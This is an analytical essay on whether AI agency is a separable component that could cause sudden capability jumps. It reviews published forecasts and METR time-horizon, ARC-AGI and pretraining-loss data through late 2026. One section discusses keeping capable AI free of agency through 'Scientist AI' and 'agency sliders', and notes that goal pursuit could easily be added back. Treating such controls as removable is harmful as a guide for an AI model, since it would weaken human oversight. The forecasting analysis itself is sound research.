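A jump is a large improvement in a short time, and the separability of agency does not guarantee that an improvement will be large or fast. The prefrontal connections that support human planning may be distinct from the areas that store knowledge, but they take about twenty years to mature. An engineer who knew exactly which part an AI system was missing might also need a long time to train it. Even a part that is quick to add may achieve little if the model lacks the skills the part is meant to direct, as happened when AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop.

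A jump also doesn't require a separate part. A new training method could quickly improve abilities that are spread throughout a network, as in the example with ten processes. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the addition task shows how large such a gain can be. So premise 2, that agency is separate, and premise 3, that adding it takes few resources, need separate evidence. That agency can be added quickly is a further assumption, because something can take few resources to develop but still take a long time.

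Whether agency is separable would affect who could cause a jump. If agency is a separate part that works with any model, a small group could build it and attach it to models that other companies have already released. If agency comes from training the whole network, a jump is more likely to come from a developer with the money and computing power for that training, and to arrive with a new model.

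### Published forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast is probably the best-known one that relies on unused capability. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that models had great raw abilities but were "hobbled" in obvious ways, and that "unhobbling" them would turn chatbots into something like remote co-workers by 2027. He wanted to give them the background a new employee picks up in the first month, let them use a computer as a person does, and teach them to think about a problem for much longer.

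He called the last of these a "test-time compute overhang". He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, about what a person thinks in a few minutes. Several million tokens would correspond to months of work. A researcher had found that in the board game Hex, about 16 times as much computing during play could replace ten times as much during training. Aschenbrenner reckoned that if language models worked the same way, using 10,000 times as many tokens might match roughly 1,000 times as much training, or something like the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make this possible, since the model only needed "a few extra skills on top".

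This comes close to premise 3, but the case for a single missing part is weaker. Aschenbrenner lists several obstacles, so his forecast has more in common with the view that control is several processes. He also reports that unhobbling had already raised GPT-4's score on METR's agent tasks in stages, from 5% for the base model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolds.

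Most of his forecast also rests on steady trends. He expected computing power and algorithmic efficiency each to improve about threefold a year, with unhobbling adding "step-changes" in usefulness. The jump he described in most detail was economic. Companies would have to rearrange their work to use half-finished agents, so many might wait until an agent could join the staff. AI's economic value could then jump even if its abilities had improved smoothly. He allowed that unhobbling might not go that far and the world might get only expert chatbots.

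Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, provide the best support for the claim that useful additions can be cheap. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a search engine or putting it in a scaffold. To compare them, they used a measure called the compute-equivalent gain:

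gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the technique / training compute actually used

A small model called Toolformer, trained to use a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the improvement on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques gave an improvement equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run.

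These are large gains. If training compute grows about threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a gain of 5 equals about 17 months of that growth and a gain of 20 equals about two and a half years. But most apply to particular kinds of task, and many techniques only work once a model is large enough. Some also take much more computing to run. One agent scaffold achieved a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much computing for each answer.

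Davidson and colleagues reviewed existing work rather than running their own experiments. They expected researchers to keep finding and combining such techniques, but they did not predict a single jump and said it was unclear how large the total improvement could be. If new techniques arrived steadily, their gains would become part of the trend, even if each one caused a small jump on some test. The review therefore supports premise 3 for many separate improvements, but it doesn't identify agency as one component that would enable the rest.

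The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a much sharper jump, for a different reason. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that language models will never be able to carry out projects such as founding a large company without human help, whatever scaffold or further training they receive. Byrnes thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. He expects someone to eventually discover a new kind of AI based on that core, and thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He guesses that training this AI to human level would need only about one gaming graphics card.

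Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on premise 2. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. His core would provide both reasoning and the ability to run a project, rather than being added to an existing language model as an executive layer. This is closer to Duncan's single process than to a separate supervisor. Byrnes's forecast is the clearest example of predicting a very sudden jump without treating agency as a removable part.

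His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one have to fit in the genome, and people with essentially the same brain design have invented farming, science and computers. This is good evidence that a fairly compact learning algorithm can achieve a great deal, but much weaker evidence that the work left after the first impressive results would take 30 person-years or less, because a short algorithm can still be hard to get working. He also expected language models to help the search for the new approach only as another tool, like a programming library. That now looks doubtful, because in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts.

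Gradualists expect AI to become very capable without such a jump. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. One argument, which he associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that if a much more powerful approach existed, someone would already have found it because it would be so profitable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but mentions a few inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

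An intermediate position is also possible. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* examines how much of a new paradigm AI would need, and lists the main steps from the neural networks of the 1950s to models that reason at length before answering. A system that replaced language models could still share most of that history. It might then need one more discovery of the same size as earlier ones, which would make both a long delay and a complete break from the trend less likely.

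The gradualist forecast fits the view that control is spread across the whole system, but it doesn't depend on that view, since engineers can also improve a separate part a little at a time. Gradual progress can still be so fast that someone who looked only at the beginning and the end would probably call it a jump. If time horizons double every seven months, an agent that can handle one-hour tasks today will handle tasks of about 116 hours, nearly three working weeks, in four years.

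### Capable AI without agency

Some people want to use the separation between agency and intelligence to make AI safer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations but would not act to achieve goals. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) describes it as an attempt to use a non-agentic system to help with scientific research and protect against misaligned agents.

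This proposal relies on something like premise 2, because its developers would have to leave out agency without losing much understanding. If control is fluid intelligence, they could not fully separate the two. A system that could plan experiments could plan other things too, and its safety would depend on whether it had goals of its own and the means to pursue them. The view that control is several processes is more encouraging. LD could answer questions though he rarely started anything himself, so a system might be able to reason on request without much initiative. But LD also planned poorly, and the designers of a Scientist AI would want it to be able to plan.

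Boddy and Joseph prefer to limit agency rather than remove it. They define it by how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it can proceed without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal. They suggest finding patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to each of these properties and turning them up or down with "agency sliders". Regulators could set lower limits for riskier uses. Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the sliders work, and turning one down might also damage the model's reasoning if agency and reasoning depend on the same processes.

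They also point out that tests of AI agents, including METR's time horizons, mix agency with intelligence. To test their sliders properly, researchers would have to check whether goal persistence can change a lot while performance on short reasoning problems stays about the same. If it can, that would also be much better evidence for premise 2 in language models than any comparison with patients.

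If premise 3 were also true, anyone who obtained a copy of a successful Scientist AI could easily add the ability to pursue goals, even if its developers had left it out. The conditions that would allow a sudden jump in capability would therefore also make it harder to keep a capable system free of agency.

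## What the record of AI agents since 2023 shows

We can recognise a sudden jump only by comparing it with an earlier trend. The longest such trend for AI agents is METR's series of time horizons, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a skilled person seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

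To find these times, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as a one-hour task. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

Each agent then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's success curve then takes the form

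chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as the task length *t* increases. A β of about 0.86 makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to what METR found.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are also based on how long the work takes someone new to the project. When METR timed fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Automatic marking is also lenient. According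 to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI solutions that passed a benchmark's tests.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table adds earlier figures from METR, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

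| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Expanded |
| Leading model | March 2025 | About 1 hour | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Expanded |
| Leading public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New and harder |

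The horizon rose from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November, little more than one doubling in nine months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours. This shortfall is weak evidence that progress slowed, because the new tasks are harder and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that only 19 of the older tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of those at least some of the time. METR also warned that the older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

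The same uncertainty affects the part of the table that looks most like a jump. A rise from 4 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours in two and a half months would mean a doubling about every two months. But the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the rise could be ordinary progress.

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

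The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and March 2025, so the uneven scale probably accounts for some of the growth in those two years, but it can't explain the growth since then.

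### A step or a steeper slope?

Suppose horizons double every seven months and developers add a part that triples them. The line on the graph steps up by about 11 months' worth of progress, then continues at its old slope. If developers instead find a better training method and keep extending it, the slope can become steeper, and the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

The record looks more like a steeper slope. At the old rate, an hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026. The reported 27 hours is nearly four times as long, which puts the models about 13 months ahead of the old trend, even though the later tasks were harder.

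It is less clear when the faster growth began. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the doubling time may already have shortened to four months in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 before. Only a few leading models come out each year, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones the analyst includes.

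Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated at around that time, but it also notes that within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and spent more computing power on each answer. The timing alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

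*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, compares companies' models on Epoch's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The growth rate of the leading score roughly doubled in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. The growth rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If something common to the whole industry had caused the acceleration, both companies should have sped up together. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

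A competing explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI was doing part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of the company, which concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Neither explanation requires a missing executive part, and both could be partly right.

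### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The best candidate for a sudden jump is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test of exploring unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to foundation results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

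METR's curve gives a rough idea of how unusual this rise was. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 4.7-fold in eight months. With β at 0.86, this multiplies the odds of success by 4.7^0.86, or about 3.8. That would raise a score of 1% to about 4%, which is far less than it actually rose.

This comparison assumes that success rises with ability as gradually on ARC-AGI-3 as on METR's tasks. For a 4.7-fold increase in horizon to raise the score from 1% to 70%, β would have to be about 3.5. That is possible if the environments are all about equally difficult, because an improving model would then start solving most of them at around the same time. METR's tasks vary much more in difficulty, so its curve is flatter. Once a test is public, developers can also train models on similar problems, which would raise scores on that test faster than general ability.

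The results in between don't show exactly when the rise happened, or whether it came with a single model or in several stages. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was already in use by October. Kamradt's report that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for actions on 96% of levels suggests that much of the improvement came before its successor, but that figure measures efficiency, not overall score. A score under 1% also hides earlier progress. A model that improved from 0.1% to 0.9% would have raised its odds of success about ninefold, but the result would still look like almost complete failure.

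### What the two setups reveal

GPT-6.2 Astra had the same parameters in both setups, so the adapted setup accounts for the last 29.7 percentage points of its score, but the model scored the first 70 without it.

We can't divide the whole rise between model and setup without knowing how the March 2026 models would score on an equally well-adapted setup. If they scored 2%, almost all the progress came from better models, and the adaptation was useful only once those models existed. If they scored 50%, the March 2026 models already had a lot of capability that the standard setup did not let them use.

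The adapted setup may also have worked by removing an obstacle, such as a format that didn't suit the model's training. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, which fits this explanation, though Fable could also be better at the test. So the 29.7-point gain shows that scaffolds still matter, but not that the adapted one supplied a missing ability to plan or maintain goals.

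### Did agency improve alone?

If developers had added agency to models that already reasoned well, agentic scores should have risen much faster than reasoning scores. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from the same foundation, allows a comparison because its puzzles are fixed and don't require exploration. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Models therefore also became much better at unfamiliar puzzles that require little agency, although over 18 months rather than eight.

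Epoch's general index also rose faster after reasoning models arrived. The index combines different tests, so it is weaker evidence than separate scores for reasoning and acting would be. Still, there was no long period in which agents improved but general capability did not.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures but not on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This suggests a difference, because a test with few attempts and no tools would benefit least if developers had mostly improved models' ability to use tools and keep working. But Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning simply hasn't focused on this type of test. Progress on WeirdML was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons on the test rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling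 about every 4.8 months.

METR also looked at how agents fail. It examined 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model.

| Main problem | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The most obvious improvement was in responding to failure, which is part of monitoring. Giving up too early did not become rarer in the same way. o1's failures came from harder tasks than GPT-4's, so the table can't show that o1 was less persistent. But it does suggest that the components of agency didn't all improve together.

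METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If models had lacked a general capacity for organising their own work, we might have expected them to stall on the messier tasks while improving on the tidier ones.

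The slowest progress seems to be in judgement. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's study of real office work. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, which probably explains this pattern better than a missing capacity to act.

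### Predicting text and completing tasks

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, the error in predicting text after the first stage of training, doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning. The loss can therefore help separate improvements in the base model from improvements made afterwards.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, although the two had almost equal pretraining losses. It attributes much of the improvement to reinforcement learning. The comparison is some of the best evidence that a base model can have a lot of unused capability. However, the score measures general capability, so the extra training improved more than the ability to act.

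Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. From 2022 to February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

The exact size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) says METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how analysts fit the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

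gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This would be a real overhang, but of research and computing power rather than of capability inside a finished model. If gw is right, the break came from improving the base models in many ways and did not involve adding agency to them.

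ARC-AGI-3 scores rose during the same months. Better text prediction may have helped, so the whole rise shouldn't be credited to agency. But text prediction probably doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup even though the acceleration in Anthropic's loss was less clear.

According to Techkoll, METR found no corresponding break in either Epoch's general index or its own. METR's tentative hypothesis is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, and that improving this can raise scores even when loss hardly changes.

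Together, these results look a little like a double dissociation. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose while loss stayed about the same, and in 2026 loss began to fall much faster while capability continued on its existing trend. The second dissociation is much weaker than the first because capability was still rising. The two things that separated are also not necessarily knowledge and agency, since making good use of a longer chain of reasoning helps with mathematics problems as well as long projects.

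### How the forecasts did

Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by about August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. Six months later, Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours, though its confidence interval is wide.

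In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out, she decided this was much too low and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours doesn't show that her revision was a mistake, even though it is close to her first forecast. She had made both forecasts for tasks like the old ones, and METR had since switched to harder tasks.

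METR's original extrapolation now looks too slow. It implied that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. METR's November figures don't yet show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay, predicted for 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning grew to use a large share of computing power.

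*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has a mixed record so far. On one of its curves, horizons would grow at an increasing rate, and 80% horizons would reach about four hours by the end of 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. But by November 2026, Mowshowitz thought the acceleration of research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

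Aschenbrenner seems to have been largely right that letting models reason for longer would make them much more capable. He was probably too optimistic that a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough, because Kaplan, according to Techkoll, attributes large gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI would be able to work as a remote co-worker by 2027, which it is too early to judge.

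The record so far weighs against Tian and colleagues' claim that agency can't emerge from more training. Time horizons grew quickly as developers trained models further, and METR's general-purpose scaffolds performed about as well as more specialised products. Byrnes's forecast is harder to assess because he expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI. The rapid improvement of language models counts against his view of their limits but doesn't show whether such a jump will happen.

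### Which views of control fit the record?

The steeper slope fits most naturally if control is fluid intelligence or is spread across the whole system, because better training could then improve reasoning and agency together. But it would also fit a separate controller that developers improved a little with each model. The slope therefore counts only against a separate controller that developers could perfect quickly.

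The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is just as ambiguous. It could have come from a newly working controller, from the repair of one weak process that had held back the others, or from a broad improvement on a test whose environments were about equally hard. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 and the faster fall in pretraining loss both make it less likely that only agency improved.

METR's comparison of GPT-4 and o1 favours the view that control is several processes, because repeating failed actions became much rarer while giving up early did not. But the sample was small and the tasks differed between the models. A fairer comparison would use tasks on which both models succeed equally often and measure whether the proportions of the two errors still differed.
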